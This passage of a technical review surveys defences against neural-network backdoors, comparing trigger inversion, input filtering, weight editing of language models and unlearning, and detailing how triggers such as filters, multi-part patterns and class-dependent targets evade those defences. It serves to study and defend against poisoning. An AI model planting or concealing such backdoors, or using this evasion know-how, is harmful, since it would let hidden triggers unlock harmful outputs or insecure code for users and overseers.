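Some trigger types overlap, which may help the defender. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten types of image trigger in the same classifiers, each in 1% of the training data, and the average ASR was 98.5%. When they planted the triggers one after another, some backdoors also responded to other types of trigger. For example, the backdoor from a checkerboard patch responded every time to a trigger whose pattern varies from image to image. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers have similar pixel patterns. A submodel that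 learns one type might therefore also cover a related type, although the types' names don't show which ones are related.

Their experiments also included attacks in which different triggered images led to different classes, and detection methods for finished models were much less accurate against these. Graf and colleagues tested only mixtures with a single target class, so their results do not show whether NPoE would perform better.

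DPoE and NPoE classify text, but many newer attacks target models that generate it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) mentions triggers that unlock harmful answers or make a model write exploitable code. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) defend generative models without submodels, but their experiments directly test whether a few known triggers can represent unknown ones.

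Before training, Kim and Lee add four triggers of their own to the data. Each trigger is a meaningless pair of letters, such as "mn", and is paired with a response of random words. The model learns these backdoors together with the attacker's. Kim and Lee then fine-tune it on 128 clean examples, with and without their own triggers, so that it gives normal answers in both cases. The attacker's backdoor should disappear too if the model uses some of the same internal features for all the backdoors.

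The four known triggers were all rare words, but the method also worked against triggers based on a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method reduced the ASR from 36–96% to below 4% in every test. Knowing one type of trigger was enough to defend against three others, so a defender may not always need a complete list of trigger types.

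The number of known triggers mattered a lot, however. On a smaller model, one known trigger left the ASR of the sentence-structure attack at 99%. Two or four triggers reduced all four attacks to below 2%, but with six the ASR rose again, to between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee think that too many examples teach the model to respond oddly to anything odd in the input. They tested this on only one model and one kind of harmful behaviour, so the best number may differ for other models or behaviours. A defender could look for the best number by planting test attacks, but would again have to decide which types of trigger to test.

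## Whether removing the backdoor requires retraining

MESA requires retraining in the sense that the defender has to fine-tune the backdoored model, though not train a new one from scratch. Its generators only find triggers, and the model's weights stay fixed while the generators learn, so the backdoor remains as effective as before until the defender fine-tunes the model. Some other methods leave the model's weights alone or edit them with a formula.

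### MESA's repair step

Once the defender has found the target class and trained a generator $G_i$ for it, the repair minimises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{(m,y)\in\mathcal{D}'} \Big[(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}\big(P(m),\, y\big) \;+\; r\,\mathcal{L}\big(P(Apply(m,G_i(z))),\, y\big)\Big],
$$

where $\mathcal{D}'$ is the defender's set of clean images and $z$ is the generator's random input. This is the attacker's own loss with two changes. A freshly generated trigger $G_i(z)$ replaces the original trigger $x$, and the correct label $y$ replaces the target class $c$.

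At each step, the defender draws a batch of triggers from the generator, adds them to a small fraction $r$ of the images (about 1%), keeps the correct labels and updates the model's weights. Qiao and colleagues did this for ten epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size as in the attack. Only one or two images in a batch of 128 had a trigger. Keeping $r$ this small protects clean accuracy, and they saw no drop in it after the repair.

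The repair used about 800 triggered images, compared with about 5,000 for the attack, but still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of every original trigger to below 9.1%.

Qiao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning with the generated triggers. A defender could also use the triggers for pruning, which removes the neurons that respond to a recovered trigger, but they note that pruning fails against attackers who plan for it.

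More recent work still uses fine-tuning but tries to limit its side effects. *UPGP* (2026) describes a method that removes the part of each unlearning step that would affect the model's behaviour on normal inputs. Across six attack scenarios, the method lowered the average attack success rate by 96 percentage points while maintaining performance on the main task.

### The alternatives compared

Training from scratch on clean data is the most thorough option, because the new model is never trained on a poisoned example. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) treats such a model as the gold standard for judging repairs, but notes that retraining is expensive and that many defenders lack the clean data. Nested product of experts can train on poisoned data, but it still needs the whole training set.

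Even a model trained only on clean data, the gold standard for backdoor removal, makes mistakes on triggered inputs. When Chapagain and colleagues trained Llama 2 on clean film reviews, it correctly classified 96% of reviews with a rare-word trigger, but only 79% of reviews rewritten to have a particular sentence structure. The rewriting probably makes some reviews harder to understand. A repaired model that makes the same mistakes may therefore have no backdoor left.

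| Approach | What the defender trains or changes | Data the defender needs | What the defender must know about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | A new model | A full training set without poison | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning with MESA's triggers | The generators, then the model's weights | Labelled clean images | Its approximate size and the application rule |
| Fine-tuning on clean data alone | The model's weights | Labelled clean inputs | Nothing |
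| Weight orthogonalisation | Some of the model's weights, by formula | Prompts with and without the trigger, and harmful prompts with refusals and compliant answers | The trigger and the application rule |
| Input filtering | A separate network in front of the model | Labelled clean images | Nothing, or a limit on its size |
| Detection alone | Generators, or a mask and pattern for each class | Clean inputs | Its approximate size, or that it is small |

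Detection alone leaves the backdoor in place, so it helps only a defender who can do without the model.

### Filtering the input

Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to clean each image before it reaches the classifier. They had been unable to recover the triggers of an attack that uses a different trigger for every image, either with Neural Cleanse or with three methods of their own, but a filter may still remove a trigger that cannot be reconstructed.

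Their variational filter is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which rebuilds each picture $m$ from a short code $z$. If $m^\circ$ is the rebuilt version, the filter minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}\big(P(m^\circ),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 \lVert m^\circ - m\rVert \;+\; \lambda_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid m)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).
$$

The first term rewards the filter when the unchanged classifier $P$ gives the rebuilt picture its correct label. The second keeps the rebuilt picture close to the original. The third penalizes differences between the code's distribution for this picture, $q(z\mid m)$, and standard random noise. A code that looked like noise for every picture would carry no information about any of them, so this term limits how much detail the code carries.

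The filter trains only on clean pictures. It learns to use its limited code for what the classifier needs and what ordinary pictures have in common, which does not include triggers. Without the third term, which imposes this limit, an attack that blends whole images into the picture had an ASR of 37% on CIFAR-10 after filtering, compared with 11% with the term.

Their adversarial filter also trains on artificial triggers. A generator produces a mask and a pattern for a randomly chosen class and is trained to make the classifier predict that class even after filtering. The filter learns to restore the original picture and its label. The generator resembles MESA's, but it is trained against the filter, and the defender doesn't have to find the target class first. The mask size must be limited, because the generator otherwise tends to defeat the filter by making its triggers larger.

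The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where every attack had an ASR above 99% before filtering. The losses are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Type of trigger | ASR, variational | Loss, variational | ASR, adversarial | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several patches | 2.5% | 7.7 | 2.4% | 5.6 |
| Blended noise | 1.2% | 6.4 | 1.1% | 4.9 |
| Blended images | 10.5% | 7.5 | 2.0% | 5.2 |
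| A different trigger for each image | 3.1% | 7.7 | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 4.0% | 8.0 | 1.2% | 4.3 |

Even on a model without a backdoor, the variational filter lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and the adversarial filter lowered it by 4.7. The drop depends heavily on the images, and on German traffic signs it was at most 0.6 points for either filter.

On CIFAR-10, Do and colleagues also ran Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes the classifier on clean images. It lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 to 3.9 points and brought the ASR of four attacks below 2%, but left the ASR of the patches at 36%. The filters were more consistent across attacks but reduced clean accuracy more.

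To avoid the loss, the defender can instead use the filter to detect triggered pictures, by running the classifier on both the original and the filtered picture. If the two predictions agree, the system keeps the original prediction, and if they differ, it rejects the picture. On CIFAR-10, this missed 1% to 11% of triggered pictures, depending on the filter and the attack, and rejected 8% to 12% of clean ones.

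A filter cannot restore the part of a picture that a trigger covers. When the trigger was a patch of 23 by 23 pixels, about half of a CIFAR-10 picture, the variational filter kept the ASR at 7%, but accuracy on the filtered triggered pictures was 78 percentage points lower than accuracy on clean, unfiltered pictures. It makes more sense to reject such pictures than to classify them.

The filters still worked fairly well with less data. Do and colleagues normally used 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 350 images and equally long training, the variational filter lost 11 points of clean accuracy and left an ASR of 5% for triggers that differ from image to image. However, they chose the compression weight $\lambda_2$ by measuring how well the filter restored triggered images, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do. Such a defender could instead reuse their value, which also worked best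 on the other datasets.

The classifier behind the filter still has its backdoor. If someone copies the classifier without the filter, the original trigger works again. An attacker who knows about the filter could also look for patterns that survive it, and the attacks in these experiments were not designed to do that.

### Editing the weights

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that removes backdoors from language models without fine-tuning. NEEDLE assumes that the defender already knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, so another method has to find the trigger first.

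NEEDLE starts from the difference between the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger. After removing the part that points along the ordinary average, it scales the difference to length one. This gives a backdoor direction $d$, much like the one that Abad and colleagues compute for images. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. If the weight matrix $W$ produces that output, the edit

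$$
W' = W - d\,(d^\top W)
$$

ensures that $d^\top W' = 0$, so this part of the layer can no longer add anything along $d$. This is weight orthogonalisation, because the layer's output is now at right angles to the backdoor direction.

In one test on Gemma, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the simple edit also made harmful answers 14 percentage points more common. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it weakens those refusals.

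Kim and colleagues therefore collect four refusal directions as the columns of a matrix $R$, and edit along the part of $d$ that is at right angles to all of them:

$$
u = d - RR^\top d, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(d^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.
$$

For example, suppose the model has only two internal numbers, refusal points along $(1, 0)$, and the backdoor points along $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. A layer that outputs $(1, 1)$ has a backdoor component of $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. The simple edit subtracts $1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, leaving $(0.16, -0.12)$. This removes the backdoor component but also most of the refusal component. In the second version, $u = (0, 0.8)$ and the edited output is $(1, -0.75)$. Its backdoor component is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and its refusal component is still 1. However, this edit changes the output more, by a length of 1.75 instead of 1.4. The change grows as the two directions overlap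 more, and if $d$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, no such edit would exist.

NEEDLE applies the edit to layers 12 through 34, one at a time. Changes in earlier layers alter the input to later ones, so it also adds a small correction, fitted by linear regression, to bring the refusal components back towards their original values. In the same test, the full method reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14 points to 6.

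Across six attacks, the edit reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, a model of similar size. General ability fell by less than 1% on average. The most difficult attack to remove made the model refuse ordinary requests, and its ASR was still up to 15.5% after the edit. The method is designed to preserve refusals, which are also the behaviour this backdoor produces.

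Fine-tuning with the known trigger and normal answers left a much higher average ASR, about 29% on both models, because it failed on attacks that insert a secret key into computer code. The ASR for those attacks stayed between 84% and 92%. For attacks that produced an insult or a refusal, it was at most 1%, usually lower than NEEDLE's. NEEDLE had used coding prompts to find the backdoor direction for the code attacks, whereas the fine-tuning used general instructions. This may explain much of the difference, since a model that learns to ignore a trigger in ordinary requests might still respond to it when writing code.

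Editing can also include some training. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes a repair for CLIP based on task vectors. A task vector is the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning on a particular task. Here the task is responding to the trigger, and subtracting the vector should weaken that behaviour. The method worked both with a known trigger and with one the defender had reconstructed from the model.

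### What remains after a repair

Most of these results are attack success rates for the original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because alternative triggers can still activate the backdoor after the original stops working.

The paper's abstract claims a proof that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. The paper gives a definition, an assumption and an informal argument, but no theorem. It defines a trigger as any small change to the input that very probably leads to the target class. It assumes that triggers and models are both robust, meaning that most small disturbances of a triggered input leave it in the target class, and most small disturbances of a clean input leave it in its correct class.

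A weak version of the claim follows directly. Adding a little noise to the original trigger produces a slightly different trigger that usually works as well. The claim that very different patterns also work takes three further steps:

1. The original trigger moves the internal features of most inputs in roughly the same direction $d$.
2. The last layer turns movement along $d$ into a higher score for the target class.
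3. The network reduces a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values to 512 features, so many different changes to the picture can produce the same movement.

Abad and colleagues support the second step with measurements and consider the first a reasonable expectation. The third also holds for clean networks, where many different changes can raise the score of any given class. The argument makes alternative triggers plausible, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable or that they depend on the backdoor.

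The experiments cover three kinds of repair, all of which change the model's weights. BAN fine-tunes the model while applying the most harmful disturbance to its neurons that BAN can find. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate of four original triggers to between 9% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 74% to 87% of pictures. After Neural Attention Distillation, the original triggers succeeded on 8% to 10% and the alternatives on 63% to 85%.

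The third repair was unlearning with the original trigger and correct labels, the ideal case that MESA is meant to approximate. It reduced the success rate of most original triggers to near chance, but failed on triggers that differ from image to image. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective, especially when Abad and colleagues allowed larger changes to the image.

The paper's introduction gives the success rate of alternative triggers after a repair as more than 90%, which is higher than any figure for BAN and distillation. That number better matches a further experiment, in which the researchers unlearned the alternative triggers themselves and then searched for new ones. For three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, the new triggers worked on at least 95% of pictures, and even the triggers used in the unlearning worked almost as well as before. MESA's triggers, by contrast,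 helped remove the original trigger. One likely reason is that each MESA trigger works on many pictures, so the model can learn to ignore a common pattern, while each of these alternative triggers fits one picture.

The experiments also lack an important control, because Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers and didn't search them for alternative ones. Clean models are usually vulnerable to such searches too, so the search might also have reached a success rate of 63% to 87% on a clean model. In that case, the repair would have removed the backdoor and left only the weakness that clean models usually have.

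Another of their results gives this explanation some support. When they looked for small changes that would cause any mistake, the backdoored models rarely chose the target class. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is present but far from most inputs. The result also means that planting a backdoor had not made the target class the easiest wrong answer to reach.

### When one repair disables several backdoors

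Results from experiments on language models are more hopeful. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one trigger can disable others that were not included in the training.

They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave each eight backdoors. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. Each trigger consisted of three rare words. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary texts, left the text after it unchanged, and trained the model for 20 steps. Each step used 1,024 texts, so the model saw the trigger only about 200 times.

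On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Further training on the same kind of text without triggers left all eight backdoors working, so the model was not just forgetting them. In Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted the language-switching triggers earlier, during the original training, removing either the French or the German backdoor also disabled the other.

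The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception, because they stayed almost fully effective when any of the other kinds was removed. Even removing one fixed-sentence backdoor did not reliably disable the other.

To explain when the effect spreads, Bouger and colleagues compared what different repairs do inside the model. For repair $i$ and each component $\ell$ of the network, they measured the average change in activity, $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$, on texts with a given trigger. The distance between two repairs is

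$$
\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\,\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.
$$

A trigger stopped working, often suddenly, when the distance to its own repair became small enough. On the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95.

A small distance describes the effect well, but it may not be the cause. If removing the German backdoor makes the model stop responding to the French trigger, its activity on French-triggered texts should change much as it does after the French repair. The small distance could therefore result from the German repair's success against the French trigger. The measure also compares only the size of the changes in each component, and changes of the same size can be quite different.

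Bouger and colleagues suggest deliberately planting a few backdoors and then removing them, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's. All eight of their triggers had the same form, however, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any string of three rare words. Kim and Lee's method works on the same principle, and their letter-pair triggers also helped against triggers based on sentences, structure and style, which partly eases this concern.

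### Triggers that move to another class

A repair can also change what a trigger does without disabling it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found this in text classifiers after gradient ascent, a type of unlearning that increases the model's loss on triggered examples labeled with the attacker's target class. The model learns to avoid that class, but this training doesn't teach it which class is correct.

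The derivatives of the loss show why. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $s_k$ the score from which the model computes it, then

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_k} = p_k \quad (k\neq c).
$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the target class and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The table compares gradient ascent with unlearning on the correct label for an article about sport that carries a trigger for "business". Both methods use steps of unit size.

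| Class | Probability | Change in score, gradient ascent | Change in score, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business (target) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| World news | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Sport (correct) | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.98 |

Gradient ascent boosts "world news" four times as much as it boosts the correct answer. If it continues, the trigger may cause the model to classify sports articles as world news. The attack success rate (ASR) would then be close to zero, because it counts only articles classified as business.

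*Don't Shift the Trigger* proposes a penalty that adjusts the strength of gradient ascent so that it doesn't go too far. In the CLIP experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, gradient ascent removed backdoors effectively at first but became unstable with longer training. With a reconstructed trigger, it often caused a large loss of clean accuracy.

MESA's repair uses correct labels, so it does not push triggered images towards an arbitrary class. BAERASER gave better results than MESA against two difficult attacks. However, it trains the model away from the target class, so its low attack success rate (ASR) does not show whether triggered images get their correct labels.

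Chapagain and colleagues train the model to produce the same prediction and similar internal features with and without the trigger. To evaluate a repair, they put the trigger into every test example, measure how often the model still gives the correct label, and compare the result with that of a model trained from scratch on clean data.

This measure can reverse the ranking of two repairs. In one test on Llama 2 with film reviews, the trigger was a sentence structure. The strongest competing method had an ASR of 6%, compared with 20% for Chapagain and colleagues' method. But the model repaired by the competing method labeled only 67% of all triggered reviews correctly, compared with 79% for both the model repaired by their method and the clean model. The competing method had apparently taught the model to avoid "positive" even when a review was positive.

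Chapagain and colleagues' method came closest to the clean model in 30 of 45 settings, though sometimes only narrowly. In its worst result, on news articles with Mistral, another language model, accuracy on triggered articles was 32 points below the clean model's. The defender also has to estimate the triggers by looking for suspicious examples in the training data, and they did not measure how accurate this step was. They state that the method offers no guarantee for triggers outside the estimated distribution.

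### How much of the disagreement is real

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, mainly because they test different things after the repair. Bouger and colleagues test the repaired model on other planted triggers, each of which works on many texts. Abad and colleagues search the repaired model for new patterns, which may differ for each picture. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, as most ordinary image classifiers probably would.

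The triggers also differ in how much they have in common. Three rare words are much like any other three, so a model can learn to ignore such triggers in general. A small patch and a slight warping of the whole image are less alike. The fixed-sentence backdoors show that similar triggers are not enough, since they had the same kind of trigger as the others but a different kind of behaviour.

The type of model may also matter, but the experiments cannot isolate its effect because nobody has run the same test on both language models and image classifiers. Bouger and colleagues trained large language models on general text, while Abad and colleagues fine-tuned small image classifiers for up to 20 epochs. Trigger shifting depends mostly on the loss and the measure, and it can occur in any classifier where the repair pushes predictions away from one class without pushing them toward the correct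 one.

The studies differ on whether removing one trigger also removes what the triggers share inside the model. Bouger and colleagues found that it sometimes does, while Abad and colleagues believe that it usually does not. To decide between them, researchers would need to search both repaired models and models trained from scratch on clean data for single patterns that work on many inputs. Finding more such patterns in the repaired models would be evidence of a surviving backdoor.

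## What a fixed size and shape assume, and which triggers break the assumption

Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, and MESA for patches of roughly known size. This fixed-shape assumption combines six premises, and an attacker can break each one separately:

- The trigger is small, or the defender knows its size. Sunglasses cover a large part of a face.
- The trigger is one connected region. A red square and a yellow triangle can form a trigger together without touching.
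- The trigger overwrites pixels. A colour filter calculates each new pixel from the old one.
- The pattern is the same for every input. An attacker can use a different pattern for each picture.
- There is only one trigger. A face-recognition model can respond to lipstick, coloured eyebrows or sunglasses.
- All triggered inputs go to one target class. A digit classifier can read every triggered digit as the next digit up.

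Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, planted backdoors that break five of these assumptions and ran existing defences against them. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NNoculation*, extended the comparison and added a new defence.

### Large triggers and triggers in two parts

Neural Cleanse penalises mask size when it searches for a trigger, and it identifies the attacker's target class by its unusually small mask. If the trigger is large, the penalty pushes the search away from the full pattern, and the target class's mask may be no smaller than the masks for other classes.

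On a face-recognition model that covered 1,283 people and had sunglasses as its trigger, Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class, and the patterns it recovered did not match the sunglasses in size, shape or colour. Veldanda and colleagues then supplied the target class. When the target is known, the method can sometimes find small pieces of a trigger, and unlearning cut the sunglasses' attack success rate (ASR) from almost 100% to 38%.

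MESA requires the defender to set the patch size before training the generators. A patch too small to contain the sunglasses might still contain a piece of them that triggers the backdoor. A patch that is too large can hide the features that identify a person, and large patches can also fool clean models.

The square and triangle trigger is also difficult because the backdoor activates only when both shapes are present. Neural Cleanse's mask can cover two separate regions, so it could represent this trigger, but the search probably fails to find it. Adding one shape brings little improvement until the other is in place, and the penalty on mask size works against keeping a shape that does not yet help. Even when the testers supplied the target class, Neural Cleanse's repair only lowered the ASR from 99.9% to 99.8%, so the recovered pattern apparently had nothing to do with the planted one.

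### Filters and the application rule

A MESA generator for three-by-three colour patches outputs 27 numbers, but a filter trigger can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

A generator with 3,072 outputs would not solve the problem, because a patch of that size overwrites the whole picture. The generator could then succeed by drawing a picture of the target class, which would work on any accurate model, with or without a backdoor.

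The main obstacle is the rule for applying the trigger, not the number of values that describe it. For example, a simple filter might multiply every colour value by 0.8 and add 30, turning 50 into 70 and 200 into 190. Two numbers describe this filter completely, but no patch of fixed colours can reproduce it, because the result depends on the original picture. A defender who knew the rule could search for those two numbers more easily than for a patch.

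Neural Cleanse can express this particular filter, because its mask allows values between 0 and 1. If the mask is 0.2 everywhere and the pattern is 150 everywhere, the altered value is

$$
(1-0.2)\,m + 0.2 \times 150 = 0.8\,m + 30.
$$

However, the mask then has a size of $0.2 \times 1{,}024 \approx 205$, compared with 16 for a solid four-by-four-pixel square. The size penalty steers the search away from such a mask, and even if the search found it, its size would not look suspicious. The formula also cannot express every filter, because it can only move each colour value towards a fixed value. It cannot increase contrast or mix the three colour channels, as a greyscale filter does.

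A search that makes a wrong assumption about the trigger is more likely to fail, but it can still succeed. Veldanda and Garg attacked a traffic-sign model with Gotham, a photo filter that changes the colours of the whole picture. Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class, and its repair lowered the ASR from 90% to 29%, presumably because it had found a different kind of trigger that activated the same backdoor.

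### Changing patterns, several triggers and several targets

Nguyen and Tran (2020) explain in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* that when each image has its own trigger pattern, no single small pattern activates the backdoor on every input, so Neural Cleanse finds nothing unusual. Do and colleagues turned to filtering inputs partly because of this kind of attack.

Several triggers are easier to defend against if they share a target, although Neural Cleanse may need several rounds to disable them all, as it did for the nine white squares. The lipstick, eyebrow and sunglasses triggers in the face-recognition model all led to the same person. Once Neural Cleanse had the target class, its repair reduced their ASRs to 0%, 0% and 9%.

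When each of the three triggers made the model predict a different person, the same method left attack success rates of 31% for lipstick, 0% for eyebrows and 96% for sunglasses. The model then has three separate associations to unlearn, and unlearning one does not necessarily weaken the others.

Class-dependent targets defeat the search more directly. Suppose a trigger makes a digit classifier classify 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on. With ten equally common digits, the trigger sends only a tenth of the pictures to any one class. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends more than 99% of pictures to a single class, so it would reject the original trigger. STRIP blends other pictures into the input and checks whether the prediction stays steady. It also fails, because changing the content changes this backdoor's target. Veldanda and colleagues found that STRIP missed 98% of the triggered digits.

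A defender could instead search every pair of source and target classes. This means 90 searches instead of ten for ten digits, and about 1.6 million for the 1,283 people in the face-recognition model. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours to search those 1,283 classes once, so searching every pair at the same speed would take about nine months. Searching pairs would also help against source-specific backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on inputs from certain classes.

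### Failures with small, fixed patches

Neural Cleanse can also fail when all six premises hold. Qiu, Ma and colleagues proved that it can never flag a model with only two classes (*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, 2022).

The proof takes a few lines. Let the two masks have sizes $t_1 < t_2$. The median of two numbers is their average, so both masks are the same distance from it, $(t_2-t_1)/2$. The median of the two distances is this same number, and the anomaly index is

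$$
\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2-t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67.
$$

For a two-class model, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is 0.67 whether the masks have sizes of 99 and 100 or 1 and 1,000. Neural Cleanse flags a class only when the index exceeds 2, so it passes every two-class model as clean. A defender can instead compare the masks with those from other models, but this requires suitable models.

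Qiu and colleagues also tested four large image networks, most of them very deep, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The triggers were a white square and a white triangle, each covering 3.5% of the picture. Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in the other five. In deeper networks, the recovered patterns tended to look less like the triggers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes it harder to work backwards to the pixels.

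Reese and colleagues report that inversion also depends on usable gradients around the trigger, so a trigger's shape alone does not determine whether a search will find it.

### Side-by-side tests of MESA and Neural Cleanse

In their main comparison, Veldanda and colleagues tested defences against eight backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. An asterisk means the testers supplied the target class. For models with three triggers, the ASR is for the most effective trigger. The last column shows the complete version of NNoculation, Veldanda and colleagues' own defence.

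| Backdoor | No defence | Neural Cleanse | MESA | NNoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, class-dependent targets | 95.9 (97.8) | Failed | Failed | 0 (96.2) |
| CIFAR-10, square and triangle | 99.9 (87.7) | 99.8 (88.6)* | Out of scope | 2.3 (84.1) |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 99.8 (95.5) | 12.4 (95.2) | Out of scope | 0 (93.0) |
| Traffic signs, colour filter | 90.1 (95.1) | 29.0 (95.8) | 5.6 (93.7)* | 3.2 (92.3) |
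| Faces, sunglasses | 100.0 (97.9) | 38.1 (95.7)* | 1.9 (77.6)* | 0 (92.0) |
| Faces, lipstick | 91.5 (97.2) | 28.4 (97.1)* | Out of scope | 0 (93.2) |
| Faces, three triggers, one target | 100.0 (95.8) | 8.7 (93.4)* | Out of scope | 1.9 (92.4) |
| Faces, three triggers, three targets | 100.0 (95.9) | 95.7 (94.2)* | Out of scope | 1.2 (91.5) |

Neural Cleanse found the target class for only two of the eight backdoors, the Post-it note and the colour filter. MESA found it for none, but its only clear detection failures are the colour filter and the sunglasses. The testers considered MESA out of scope for five of the other backdoors. On the sixth, the digits, it ran out of time, and that backdoor had no single target class.

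With the target class supplied, MESA's repair worked better than Neural Cleanse's on both triggers, cutting the ASR to 5.58% for the filter and 1.88% for the sunglasses. But clean accuracy on the faces fell from 97.89% to 77.64%. The model may have learned to ignore the area around the eyes, which helps to identify people. The defender also had only nine clean pictures of each person for the repair. On the traffic signs, with about 90 pictures per class, clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

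Veldanda and Garg say they left out five backdoors because MESA assumes a trigger of fixed size, shape and location, and requires the defender to know the size and location. They saw no way to supply this information for triggers that move, have several parts or come in several kinds.

MESA needs the trigger's size but not its location, since the 2019 experiments placed triggers at random. The Post-it backdoor, which has one small trigger in varying places, is close to what those experiments covered. MESA might have worked on it with the right patch size, although the published code may have been harder to adapt than the method. The other four backdoors fit MESA's assumptions less well. The lipstick trigger follows the outline of a mouth, and the remaining three backdoors involve separate parts or triggers of different sizes.

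The 2020 and 2021 papers give identical figures for MESA, so the second is not an independent test. By contrast, the lipstick trigger's ASR after Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, fell from 91% in the 2020 paper to 2% in the 2021 paper, with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The settings evidently matter a great deal, and MESA may not have been retested with different ones.

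### Where inversion worked in TrojAI

Results from the TrojAI competitions are more favourable to trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues list results from 17 rounds and say inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. The competitions' main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

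In four rounds of image classification in 2020 and 2021, the best inversion method had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93. In a September 2022 image round, the listed AUC was 0.86. The best result was lowest, at 0.71, in a cybersecurity round on network traffic.

Results depended on the detector as well as the trigger. In the image round of February 2021, three teams scanned models from the same round and had AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. The competitors could also train their detectors on a collection of models labelled as clean or backdoored, which a defender with a single suspicious model doesn't have. The accuracy of one such detector, TopoTrigger, rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

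Some of the best scanners make stronger assumptions about shape. TopoTrigger adds a loss term that favours patterns with fewer separate pieces, and removing this term made detection worse. ODSCAN, a scanner for models that locate objects in pictures, searches only for polygonal patches, although it can adjust the polygon's outline. The justification is that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object, whereas a filter would require changing the whole scene.

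This restriction also made the search manageable. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, its average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of other scanners. So a shape assumption can be sensible when the model's use limits what an attacker can do.

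TIJO looks for backdoors that need one part of the trigger in a picture and the other in a question about it, in models that answer such questions. It searches for both parts together, which raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. It looks for the visual part in the features of detected objects instead of in the pixels. It must still assume that the trigger has one visual part and one verbal part.

Reese and colleagues describe the limits of inversion much as Veldanda and Garg do. Inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the model's internal features. It can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. Requiring a trigger to be small in the features is less strict than requiring it to be small in the picture, since a filter that changes every pixel may change only a few features.

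### When a local trigger becomes global

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested InverTune, a defence for CLIP, against different types of trigger while keeping the target class and other settings the same. InverTune first identifies the target class, then reconstructs a trigger and repairs the model. To find the target class, it optimises a small patch and checks which class the model predicts most often when the patch is present.

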